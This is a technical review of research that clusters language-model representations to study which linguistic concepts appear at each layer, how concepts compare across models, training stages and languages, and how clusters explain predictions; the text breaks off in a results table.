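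In BERT, clusters of words that share a suffix persist into higher layers than clusters based on other n-grams. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that this is because a suffix such as "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while a string such as "ome" has no grammatical function. But in RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix clusters become less common from the first layers onward, so having a grammatical function doesn't always make them persist.

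Casing clusters are rarest in the lower layers, even though a capital letter is a surface feature. This is because the model has to group names by meaning before a cluster of names can align with "title case".

The late appearance of first-word clusters is harder to explain, since BERT adds position information to every vector at the embedding layer. Perhaps this information is at first too small a part of each vector to affect the distances between them. It may matter more near the output because this version of BERT has to predict capital letters, and the first word of a sentence needs one. In RoBERTa and XLNet, first-word clusters become more common with every layer until the last few.

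Several of the rising curves include the same clusters. Of the ten clusters in BERT's last layer that Dalvi's annotators labelled as first words, six contain names of people or cities. A cluster of people's names can align with first-word position, title case, proper nouns and "person" at once, so the four similar curves are not independent evidence.

### How large the changes are

Both teams plot each category relative to its own highest point. If *a*<sub>c</sub>(*l*) is the number of clusters at layer *l* that align with category *c*, the height of the curve is

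$$h_c(l)=\frac{a_c(l)}{\max_m a_c(m)}$$

Every curve reaches 1 somewhere, however few clusters are involved. The following numbers are made up:

| Category | Clusters at layer 4 | Clusters at layer 9 | Height at layer 4 | Height at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | 20 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Parts of speech | 150 | 250 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The curves show where each category peaks, but not which category is most common at a layer. At layer 4, for example, the suffix curve is higher than the part-of-speech curve, although clusters that align with a part of speech are more than seven times as common. Suffixes account for about 1% of clusters on average in the cased version of BERT. N-grams and suffixes are much more prominent in the lower layers of the multilingual models.

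The changes across layers appear moderate in the unnormalized figures. For BERT-uncased, about 21% of clusters align with a part of speech at the best layer, compared with an average of 16% over all layers. For multilingual BERT, the figures are 38.9% and 26%. An average layer therefore has two thirds to three quarters as many of these clusters as the best one.

Sajjad and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 clusters and, separately, on a second sample of the same news collection, limited to words seen 2 to 10 times. The trends largely held, though the WordNet and LIWC curves changed slightly in the second sample, which the team attributes to its many proper nouns.

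These checks make it unlikely that the trends depend on one value of K or one set of words. None of them used a different kind of text, clustering algorithm or distance measure. The distance measure matters most for comparisons with layer 11, where one dimension dominates BERT's vectors.

An untrained model would also be a useful control here, since shared word pieces alone could produce n-gram clusters at the embedding layer. Random vectors would not group family members or religious terms, so the WordNet and LIWC clusters in the early layers are better evidence of learning than the n-gram clusters.

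### ALBERT, XLNet and multilingual BERT

ALBERT applies the same weights at all 12 layers, and its curves vary less from layer to layer than those of the other models. Its last layers still contain clusters for every kind of category that Sajjad and colleagues tested. The smaller variation fits the idea that layers in the other models differ partly because each has its own weights, which can specialize during training. Some variation remains in ALBERT because its vectors still change as they pass through the network.

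In XLNet and multilingual BERT, the number of clusters that align with parts of speech and chunks drops sharply in the last layers, while BERT keeps many more of them. Both teams attribute such drops to the training objective, which they say makes the last layers group vectors in ways that suit the model's predictions but may not match linguistic categories.

The training objective can't fully explain the difference, because multilingual BERT, like BERT, was trained to fill in hidden words. Multilingual BERT's larger vocabulary of word pieces from many languages might explain it, since the last layer's output is used to choose among those pieces.

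XLNet's drop could also come from the few dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found in its last layers. Those dimensions would largely determine the clusters, even if the others still held grammatical information. However, a 2020 study of individual neurons by Durrani and others, which Sajjad and colleagues cite, also found that XLNet keeps linguistic information mainly in earlier layers, while BERT retains it in deeper ones. Standardizing XLNet's vectors and clustering them again would show how much of the drop remains.

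### Why meaning appears both early and late

Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the lower layers encode "lexical and meaning-related knowledge" and that the higher layers learn semantic relations. These conclusions are compatible because they refer to different kinds of meaning.

BERT's lower layers group words by similarity regardless of context, with clusters for family relations and directions in space. A model can group "aunt" with "mother" without reading a sentence, and the word vectors of 2013 already captured such similarities with one vector per word. WordNet and LIWC labels suit these clusters because those labels also attach to the word itself.

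The later kind is what a word means in a particular sentence. Semantic tags measure it better, because the tagger uses the sentence to choose a tag. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites two older results that fit this distinction. Vulić and others found in 2020 that information about individual words is concentrated in lower layers, and Ethayarajh found in 2019 that representations become more specific to their context in higher ones.

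The fall in WordNet and LIWC matches therefore doesn't mean that the upper layers lose word meaning. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", "smoked" means "beat", so an upper layer might well cluster this occurrence with "beat" and "thrashed". If a word list puts "smoked" under consumption and the others under competition, the cluster is less likely to align with any category, even though the grouping is correct.

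The tendency for later layers to carry more information about word meaning may also apply mainly to encoders. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that Liu and others tested Llama-2 in 2024 on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its representations were most informative at around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in encoders later layers are usually more informative. A decoder's later layers have to predict the next word, so they may keep less information about the meaning of the current one.

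### Comparison with probes

Probing studies had already compared BERT's layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. For each task they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The improvement from adding layer *l* is

$$\Delta^{(l)}=\text{Score}^{(l)}-\text{Score}^{(l-1)}$$

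and the *expected layer* for the task is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{E}=\frac{\sum_{l\ge1} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l\ge1}\Delta^{(l)}}$$

For example, if the score rises from 0.80 at the embedding layer to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 over the next three layers, the expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.02) / 0.16 = 1.5. The 0.80 doesn't count because the probe reaches it without any context.

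In the 24-layer version of BERT, the order from earlier to later layers was parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version had the same general order. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

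Probes detect parts of speech at earlier layers than other linguistic properties, but clusters align with parts of speech most often at layers 8 to 10 of 12. Even at the embedding layer, Tenney and colleagues' probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. A probe can do this because it can use information that has little effect on the distances between vectors. Clustering depends on those distances, so clusters align with parts of speech only once word class is one of the main influences on which vectors are close together.

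The 89% figure also weakens Sajjad and colleagues' explanation that part-of-speech clusters become more common because context becomes available. If most words' tags can be guessed without context, the embedding layer could contain many clusters that match them. It has few because words lie close together there for other reasons, so a cluster about religion may contain nouns, verbs and adjectives. Context must still account for some of the rise, particularly since the 89% includes very common words such as "the", which are easy to tag and which the clustering studies excluded or capped.

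Tenney and colleagues also gave a probe all the layers at once and measured the weight on each. The weights were concentrated at layers 9 to 20 of 24, which correspond to about layers 5 to 10 in a 12-layer model. Sajjad and colleagues cite a similar result by Nelson Liu and others, whose probes for chunks and CCG did best at layers 7 and 8. Probing and clustering therefore give fairly similar results for which layers are most useful for grammar, even though probes can detect it in much earlier layers.

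Clustering has not confirmed the order of tasks found with probes. In BERT, the curves for parts of speech, chunks, CCG and semantic tags have similar shapes. Semantic tags such as "person" or "colour" describe single words, while the tasks that come last with probes concern relations between phrases. A cluster of single words can't align with a category like "refers to the same person as an earlier phrase", so the method could miss that part of the order.

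The order also holds only on average. In the sentence about Toronto, the probes first classified "Toronto" as a place, then as an organization (the sports team) after labeling it as the thing that was "smoked". Here the model used a higher-level relation to settle a lower-level classification. Counting the aligned clusters at each layer wouldn't show this kind of change, but one could look for it by following this occurrence of "Toronto" from layer to layer and checking whether it moves from a cluster of cities to one of teams.

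### Llama and Qwen

Specht and colleagues looked for similar trends in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using their labelling model's classification of each cluster as syntactic, semantic or mixed. The labelling model also judged whether the tokens and their preceding context explained a cluster, or whether the predicted next tokens did. The table gives percentages of clusters over all layers:

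| Model | Syntactic | Semantic | Mixed | Explained by input only | Explained by input and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.1 | 45.7 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen | 53.2 | 39.8 | 7.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 |

The share of syntactic clusters stays fairly high through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's, then shrinks as the share of mixed clusters grows. Clusters explained by both the input and the predictions also become more common in later layers, as expected in a model that predicts the next token. The labelling model classified no cluster as explained by predictions alone, but the prompt may have discouraged that answer by calling the predictions "auxiliary evidence".

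Mixed clusters remain a minority. Assuming each layer has a similar number of clusters, they make up on average at most about 21% of the clusters in the last third of Qwen's layers and about 18% of those in the second half of Llama's.

Specht and colleagues see partial agreement with Tenney and colleagues, who found syntax in earlier layers than meaning. However, the prompt Specht and colleagues use defines "syntactic" much more broadly, to include word form, punctuation, formatting, pieces of words and sentence position, as well as grammatical function. BERT's early n-gram clusters and its late first-word clusters would both count as syntactic under this definition, so the high syntactic share in early layers could reflect spelling and repeated punctuation more than grammar. "Semantic" is also broad, and doesn't separate a word's general meaning from its meaning in context.

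Mixed clusters become more common in later layers, possibly because those layers combine grammar and meaning, for example by grouping verbs that share both a tense and a topic. But clusters also become less distinct with depth, and a labelling model might classify a poorly separated cluster as mixed because it contains unrelated tokens. One cluster in the last layer of Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama, was labelled "Function words and metals", which looks more like a poor grouping than a combined concept.

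Token coverage falls with depth, from about 0.65 to 0.4, which could also change the percentages. Suppose a layer has 160 syntactic, 120 semantic and 20 mixed clusters. If the tokens in 50 of the syntactic clusters are treated as noise at the next layer and nothing else changes, the syntactic share falls from 53% to 44% and the mixed share rises from 6.7% to 8%, even though no new mixed cluster has formed. The percentages also count all clusters equally, regardless of size, and leave out the tokens treated as noise, which are the majority in later layers.

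Surface form may not fade steadily in larger models either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identified the input token from its vector very accurately in the earliest layers, less accurately in the middle, somewhat better in later layers, and worse again near the end. The paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from word form to meaning. The probe results don't show that clusters based on spelling also return in later layers. Matching the Llama and Qwen clusters to n-grams, parts of speech and the other categories used for BERT would test this directly, and would also show how much of the early "syntactic" share is grammar.

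## Comparing the concepts of two models, training stages or languages

Clustering the representations of two models produces two separately numbered lists, so cluster 17 in one doesn't necessarily correspond to cluster 17 in the other. Even corresponding clusters, such as those of month names, may contain slightly different words. Researchers have mainly compared such lists either by looking for clusters that contain the same words, or by running the same text through both models and checking whether the same tokens are grouped together.

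### Matching clusters by their words

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani and colleagues compared BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each task, they ran the training text through both versions of a model and used Ward's method to form 600 clusters per layer. They then applied the alignment rule for linguistic categories, replacing the category with a cluster from the other version and setting θ to 0.95, so a cluster aligns with another only if at least 95% of its distinct words also appear in the other. They counted only clusters with more than five distinct words.

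This rule is strict. A cluster with fewer than 20 words matches only if all its words reappear together, because losing one word out of 19 leaves 94.7%. The rule is also one-sided, so a cluster of 10 words matches a cluster of 200 that contains them all, but the large cluster doesn't match the small one.

At the embedding layer, the overlap in concepts between the original and sentiment-tuned versions was 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-R and 38% for ALBERT. The overlap shrank with depth and vanished near the output. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers kept any of the original concepts. The team suggest that ALBERT's shared weights leave it less room to preserve old knowledge while learning a new task.

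The team conclude from the incomplete overlap in the lower layers that fine-tuning substantially changes the whole network. But some of the mismatch probably comes from their strict rule for matching clusters. Even when they compared layers within an original model, without fine-tuning, at most 40% of clusters matched in the lower layers and fewer than 10% in the higher ones. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds and comparing the results would show how much overlap to expect when only the seed differs.

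### What replaces the old concepts

In BERT tuned for sentiment, fewer than 5% of the clusters in the last layers matched a part of speech. When the team tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, the share was about 84%, compared with at most 23% in the original model. The upper layers seem to reorganize around whatever distinctions the task requires. The 84% figure is less certain, because Hawasly and colleagues found 47.8% for the last layer of a BERT tagger using the same algorithm, number of clusters and threshold. The two teams may have used different text or counted small clusters differently.

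After sentiment tuning, the overall share of clusters that matched a semantic tag fell the most in ALBERT, from 27.3% to 5.3%. In BERT, it fell from 23.5% to 17.0%.

The tuned models may still encode grammar despite the decline. Durrani and colleagues cite two 2020 studies, by Merchant and others and by Mosbach and others, which found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without "catastrophic forgetting of linguistic phenomena". After sentiment tuning, a probe might still find parts of speech in the vectors, even though the vectors no longer cluster by part of speech.

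To find out what had replaced them, the team labelled a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and negative if at least 95% came from sentences labelled negative. The original models had only neutral clusters. After tuning, the final layers of all three models contained positive and negative clusters, which appeared in ALBERT from layer 3 onwards. Clusters in the hate speech models similarly became toxic or non-toxic.

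A word occurrence counts as positive if its sentence is labelled positive, so even "film" is positive in a favourable review. Positive clusters may therefore show that the model encodes its prediction for the whole sentence in every word's representation, rather than that it has learned which words express praise. The sentences also came from the model's training data. If a model got 7% of new reviews wrong, clusters that matched its predictions would contain roughly 93% of one label and fail the test. Repeating the analysis on new reviews would show how many of the clusters depend on using training sentences.

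For natural language inference, the linguistic concepts also disappeared from the upper layers, but the team found no clusters tied to the task's labels, so the method didn't identify what replaced those concepts. The labels describe how two sentences relate, which clusters of single words may not capture.

Matching clusters by their words can miss the change that sentiment tuning causes. Suppose the original model has a cluster containing "film", "movie", "plot", "script", "scene" and "story", and the tuned model splits it into occurrences from good reviews and occurrences from bad ones. Both new clusters contain the same six words, so both match the old one perfectly. Detecting the split requires tracking which cluster each occurrence belongs to in each model.

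### Comparing pairs of tokens

Concept-based alignment (CBA) compares the concepts of two models, training stages or languages by comparing how their clusterings group every pair of tokens. The clusters therefore don't need to be matched, and the two clusterings can have different numbers of clusters and vectors of different sizes. Vielhaben and colleagues introduced CBA for image models, and Specht and colleagues adapted it to language models.

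HDBSCAN, run on vectors that UMAP has reduced, gives token *i* a membership score *P*<sub>c</sub>(*i*) for each cluster *c*. The similarity of two tokens in clustering *P* is

$$s_P(i,j)=1-\tfrac12\sum_c\left|P_c(i)-P_c(j)\right|$$

For example, tokens with memberships (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0) have a similarity of 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.75. The CBA score for clusterings *P* and *Q* of the same *N* tokens is 1 minus the average disagreement over all pairs:

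$$\text{CBA}(P,Q)=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|s_P(i,j)-s_Q(i,j)\right|$$

If every token belongs fully to one cluster, the similarity is 1 for tokens in the same cluster and 0 for tokens in different ones. CBA is then the *Rand index*, the share of pairs on which the two clusterings agree. Suppose that *P* groups three tokens as {1, 2} and {3}, while *Q* groups them as {1} and {2, 3}:

| Pair | Similarity in *P* | Similarity in *Q* | Disagreement |
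|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average disagreement is 2/3, so the score is 1/3. The formula that Vielhaben and colleagues print omits the ½ in the similarity, which would make this score −1/3. Only the version with the ½ agrees with the Rand index.

### Noise tokens and the score to expect by chance

HDBSCAN leaves more than half of the tokens unclustered in a typical layer. A token that is purely noise has a membership of 0 in every cluster. Two such tokens have identical memberships, so their similarity is 1, while a noise token and a full member of a cluster have a similarity of 0.5. CBA therefore treats the noise as one cluster, although its tokens may have nothing in common.

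Specht and colleagues don't report what CBA would be by chance, but a simple model gives some idea. Suppose that both clusterings put 45% of the tokens into 300 clusters of equal size, with full memberships, and leave the rest as noise:

| Relation between the two clusterings | Expected CBA |
|---|---|
| Noise and clusters both unrelated | 0.63 |
| Same noise tokens, unrelated clusters | 0.999 |
| No noise at all, unrelated clusters | 0.993 |

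The last two scores are high because nearly all pairs of clustered tokens are in different clusters in both clusterings, and CBA counts each such pair as agreement. Real memberships are soft, which changes the numbers, so published scores aren't directly comparable with those in this table. But the table shows that CBA can depend more on which tokens are noise than on which concepts the models share.

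Statisticians have known for a long time that the Rand index approaches 1 as the number of clusters grows. The usual remedy is to rescale it:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{1-\text{expected score}}$$

Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusted Concordance Index*, extended this correction to soft memberships, using the same index as CBA. They estimate the expected score by shuffling the pairwise similarities many times. In their example of two random groupings of four objects, the raw score of 0.64 is below the shuffled average of 0.70, so the adjusted score is −0.20.

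The result depends on what one shuffles. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives one expected score for random clusterings with the same number of clusters and another for random clusterings drawn from all possible ones. For CBA, the most useful baseline would keep the noise tokens fixed and shuffle the cluster memberships of the other tokens. Any score above that baseline would have to come from the concepts.

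### Testing CBA on neighbouring layers

Specht and colleagues tested CBA on a case where they could be fairly sure of the answer. A layer should resemble the layers directly before and after it more than any others. They compared CBA with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. They used a linear version of CKA and a non-linear one called RBF. They also tried treating 512 principal components as soft concepts. The results are averages over nine models:

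| Measure | Layers whose best match is a neighbour | Neighbour's lead (z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 98.3% | 1.87 |
| CKA, linear | 97.8% | 1.29 |
| CKA, RBF | 100% | 1.71 |
| CBA | 99.7% | 2.52 |

Under all four measures, the most similar layer was nearly always a neighbour. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the best neighbour's score exceeds the average over all the other layers. CBA separates neighbours from distant layers most clearly by z-score, so the team conclude that it is the most informative measure.

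A larger lead for the top layer does not necessarily mean the scores are more accurate, though. If a layer is compared with five others, scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give the top one a z-score of 2, while 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give it only 1.4. The second set describes the model better if its layers change gradually. Neighbouring layers also probably leave many of the same tokens as noise, which would raise their CBA score however similar their concepts are.

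The test doesn't show that CBA needs density-based clusters either. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran it on image patches, 81% to 100% of layers were matched to a neighbouring layer with K-means clusters, depending on the model, and 90% to 100% with density-based ones. The gap was wider for the classification token, at 50% to 91% with K-means and 75% to 100% with density-based clusters. Specht and colleagues did not include K-means in their comparison.

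They then compared every layer of a model with every other layer. In the early layers of the larger models, each layer resembled only those close to it, which suggests steady change. The middle layers formed a block in which all the layers resembled one another, followed by another stretch of steady change and a final block near the output. The middle block was especially large in the Qwen models. GPT-2 did not follow this overall pattern.

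Linear CKA showed two blocks in Qwen3-8B but almost no detail between layers 6 and 36. The team presents this as a weakness of linear measures, but their PCA baseline is also linear and revealed structure that CKA missed. A few dominant dimensions could explain the lack of detail, since they would make most layers score as similar under linear CKA.

### Comparing Qwen with Llama

Models with different tokenizers split text differently, so Specht and colleagues matched tokens by their position in the sentence. If Qwen had one token where Llama had three, they averaged the memberships of Llama's three tokens before comparing. They kept a token only if the other model's tokens covered it exactly. Each comparison used 1,024 tokens.

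Qwen models of different sizes had similar concepts in layers at the same relative depth, both between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and between the 8- and 32-billion ones. Llama and Qwen3-8B are about the same size, but their concepts matched much less closely, and the link to relative depth was faint. Model family therefore seems to matter more than size, which makes sense because the Qwen models share a training recipe.

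Some of the difference could come from the tokenizers. Comparing Qwen with Llama requires averaging the memberships of several pieces, which blurs them, while comparisons within the Qwen family don't require it. Repeating the comparison with only the tokens that Qwen and Llama split the same way would remove this disadvantage. It would also help to know the chance score for each pair of models, since a low CBA might mean that the models leave different tokens as noise.

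### From Llama to Tulu 3

Specht and colleagues compared the same layer in Llama-3.1-8B and in the versions produced by each of the three training stages that turn it into Tulu 3. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to favour answers that people or other models preferred. The third is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Most developers release only the first and last versions of a model, but the developers of Tulu 3 also released the versions in between.

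Supervised fine-tuning changed the concepts most. The versions before and after reinforcement learning were the most alike, with a CBA of 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers. The CBA stayed above 0.8 in every comparison, and the team concludes that most concepts form during pretraining. This fits a 2025 finding they cite from Mukherjee and others that DPO left about 81% of the model's parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed parameters throughout the model.

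The order of the stages is plausible, but the scores cover a narrow range, and nobody has measured what two clusterings of the same model would score. Two runs on the same image model agreed at about 0.84. That figure may not be directly comparable, but it suggests 0.85 could be close to the highest score the method can give. If so, any effect of reinforcement learning on the concepts would be too small for CBA to detect. Clustering one Tulu version several times from different random starts would show how high that limit is.

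Alignment between most pairs of versions fell from layer 14 to layer 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22. Specht and colleagues suggest that layer 14 is particularly important for the behaviour that post-training changes. Alternatively, layer 15 of Llama may be harder to cluster, which would lower the score for every pair. The drop was much larger in comparisons with the original Llama, so fine-tuning probably explains at least some of it.

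To see which concepts had changed, the team paired the clusters of two versions one to one, keeping the total cost as low as possible. The cost of pairing cluster α with cluster β is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big|\,|P_\alpha(i)-P_\alpha(j)|-|Q_\beta(i)-Q_\beta(j)|\,\Big|$$

At layer 14, "Month names" in the supervised version matched "Month names" in the DPO version. The team lists about ten of the best and worst matches, including one at layer 15 that pairs "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". They take such mismatches as evidence that the concepts themselves change at that layer.

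The cost depends heavily on cluster size, which makes these pairs hard to interpret. With full memberships, two clusters that share no tokens and hold fractions *a* and *b* of the text have a cost of (*a* + *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*). An average Llama cluster has about 150 of the 100,000 tokens, so two unrelated clusters of that size have a cost of only 0.003. The team set the cost of leaving a cluster unmatched at 0.0025, or 0.005 for a pair, so the procedure would match the two unrelated clusters instead of leaving both unmatched. Large clusters can have a high cost even when their labels agree. "Definite article" paired with "definite article" had a cost of 0.0048 at layer 14, nearly the worst among the listed matches. Dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in at least one of the two clusters, as Sharma's team did for code, would avoid both problems.

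### Concepts shared between languages

A multilingual model might keep separate concepts for each language, or it might put "red" and German "rot" in the same cluster. *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) studied this in multilingual BERT, XLM-R and the encoder-decoder model mT5, using K-means with 600 clusters and two measures.

*Concept alignment* compares clusters found separately in each language. An English cluster aligns with a German one if the two are similar in size and at least 80% of the English words have a translation in the German cluster, according to a dictionary with up to ten translations per word. *Concept overlap* is the number of clusters, found in mixed-language text, in which two or more languages each supply at least 30% of the words.

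Up to 42% of concepts aligned between German and English in a multilingual BERT fine-tuned to recognise named entities. Alignment increased with depth. Lower layers had separate clusters for English words in "-ly" and German words in "-lich", while layer 12 had matching clusters of colours. Fine-tuning increased alignment further, even for languages not in the fine-tuning data.

Overlap with English peaked at about 80% for French and 25% for Arabic. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to how closely the languages are related, but German overlapped less than French even though it is more closely related to English. They suggest this is because of differences in word order. Spelling seems at least as likely an explanation, since English has borrowed thousands of words from French and shares no script with Arabic. One of the team's overlapping clusters consists of German and English words that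 contain "olog". Removing words that both languages spell alike would be a simple test.

High overlap is also weak evidence of shared meaning. If half the words are English and half are French, a random cluster of 20 words has a 96% chance of containing at least 30% from each language. Overlap therefore measures how little the clusters depend on language. Alignment is a better measure of shared meaning because a random cluster would rarely contain translations of 80% of another cluster's words.

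Specht and colleagues looked for concepts shared between English and Mandarin in decoder models. They clustered text in both languages together, then took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. For each sentence, they added up its tokens' memberships in each concept and scaled the totals to sum to 1. The *shared mass* of a pair is the sum, over all concepts, of the smaller of the two sentences' values. If an English sentence has values (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on three concepts and its translation has (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), the shared mass is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. As a control, they shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times.

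| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Average excess | Highest excess at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

The control matters most for Qwen3-32B, which has the highest raw score but exceeds its control by less than the other two Qwen models do. Some concepts near its output are active in almost any sentence.

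The excess peaked early, at layer 2 of 32 in Llama and between layers 7 and 10 in the Qwen models. The team's labelling model left a large part of the early excess unlabelled and classified much of the rest as semantic. The excess could simply come from numbers or names in Latin letters, which a sentence and its translation often share and two random sentences usually don't. Shuffling can't rule this out, and Llama's peak at layer 2 is early enough to make it a real concern. Deleting digits and Latin letters from the Mandarin sentences before measuring would help.

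A decoder's last layers have to predict the next word in a particular language, which could explain why alignment peaks early instead of rising with depth as it did in the encoders. In mT5's decoder, after fine-tuning for translation, Mousi and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of concepts in the final layers overlapped. The concepts could still correspond across languages even though they no longer shared clusters.

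### Whether sharing depends on training

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on training and isn't universal. They present this as evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on the same representation of the world. GPT-2 is a poor test of that idea because it was trained almost entirely on English, so it didn't learn Mandarin concepts that could be shared.

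*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes a more direct test on models that were each trained on a single language. Every pair of models aligned better than shuffled controls, and rotating one model's vectors recovered those of another. The two results are compatible because concepts can form similar shapes in separate models without being in the same place, and joint clustering detects only concepts in the same place. Peng and Søgaard, in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, also allowed for a linear mapping between languages and found very good alignment in larger models, especially for languages with similar structure.

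Training on several languages together still appears to matter. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) followed the multilingual model EuroLLM through pretraining and found that shared concept spaces appeared early and stayed fairly stable. How well a language aligned with them depended on its similarity to the other languages and on the training data. Relatively small amounts of text translated into many languages improved alignment more than text paired only with English.

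## Testing whether a concept affects the model's predictions

A cluster shows that a model's vectors contain some information, but the model may never use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three intermediate values are *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, and it outputs the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe could read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first value, yet changing that value from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

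Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for properties that probes detect, such as parts of speech, and found that a high probing score doesn't mean the model uses the property. Researchers have since run similar tests on clusters. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the model's prediction depends on.

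### How LACOAT explains a prediction

In 2024, Yu and colleagues introduced Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), which uses clusters to explain single predictions. To explain why a fine-tuned RoBERTa called a film review negative, it takes four steps:

1. **Find the clusters.** Ward's method groups the vectors of the training text at each layer, into 400 clusters for film reviews.
2. **Find the tokens that matter.** A method called integrated gradients scores every token in the review. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total.
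3. **Map those tokens to clusters.** A logistic regression classifier, trained on the clustered vectors, predicts which cluster each token's vector belongs to.
4. **Put the link into words.** ChatGPT receives the review with a sample of the cluster's contents and describes what they have in common.

Integrated gradients measures how the model's score *F* for its predicted class changes as the input grows from a baseline *x*′, here all zeros, to its actual value *x*. The contribution of the number *x*<sub>i</sub> is

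$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For example, if *F* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the input is (2, 1), the contributions are 6 and 1, which add up to the score of 7. LACOAT approximates the integral in 500 steps.

The explanations change with depth. For one negative review, the most important word belonged to a cluster of comparatives and superlatives at the embedding layer, and to a cluster of negative adjectives and adverbs at layer 6. At the last layer, the most important token in this task is the classification token, so the explanation is a cluster of whole reviews. When BERT mistook another negative review for a positive one, the matching cluster contained both praise and criticism, which was a useful sign that the prediction was doubtful.

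Step 3 introduces errors. In the last layer of the film-review models, the classifier chose the correct cluster 71% of the time for RoBERTa but only 55% for XLM-R, so many explanations would describe a neighbouring cluster. Step 4 can also mislead. When the team included the model's prediction, ChatGPT justified the label whether or not it was correct, so they withheld the prediction.

### Whether people found the explanations useful

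Four annotators assessed LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 48 yes, 2 no |
| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 44 helps, 6 neutral |
| Does ChatGPT's text help? | 17 helps, 29 neutral, 4 hinders |
| Does the text describe the cluster accurately? | 22 yes, 28 no |

The clusters did much better than ChatGPT's text, which helped with 16 of the 28 correct predictions but only 1 of the 22 incorrect ones. For most of the incorrect predictions, ChatGPT reported no relationship between the cluster and the input.

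In a second study, annotators ranked LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods in 89% of cases, including ties. Its explanations covered three layers, while those from the other methods covered one.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same approach to a CodeBERT model that identifies programming languages. Three annotators judged that the most important token explained the prediction by itself in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. For example, `<` is hard to interpret alone, but its cluster shows that it opens a block of PHP. Neither team included randomly chosen clusters to check how readily annotators would call any cluster helpful. Annotators also can't observe what the model relied on, so these studies measure how plausible and useful the explanations are, not whether they are faithful.

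### Two ways to remove a concept

Let *h* be the vector from which the model makes its prediction, and *v* the concept's centroid. The simpler method is subtraction, *h* − *v*. The other is *orthogonal projection*, which removes everything in *h* that lies along the direction of *v*:

$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Suppose *h* = (4, 3) and *v* = (3, 1). Subtracting *v* from *h* gives (1, 2). For projection, *h*·*v* is 15 and ‖*v*‖² is 10, so we subtract 1.5*v* = (4.5, 1.5) from *h*. This leaves (−0.5, 1.5), which is at a right angle to *v*. Doubling the length of *v* would change the result of subtraction to (−2, 1) but wouldn't change the result of projection.

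For LACOAT, Yu and colleagues subtracted a cluster's centroid from the classification vector in RoBERTa's last layer. As a control, they subtracted each of five random vectors of the same length as the centroid and averaged the results.

| Task | Original accuracy | Concept subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Predictions changed by concept | Predictions changed by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
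| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
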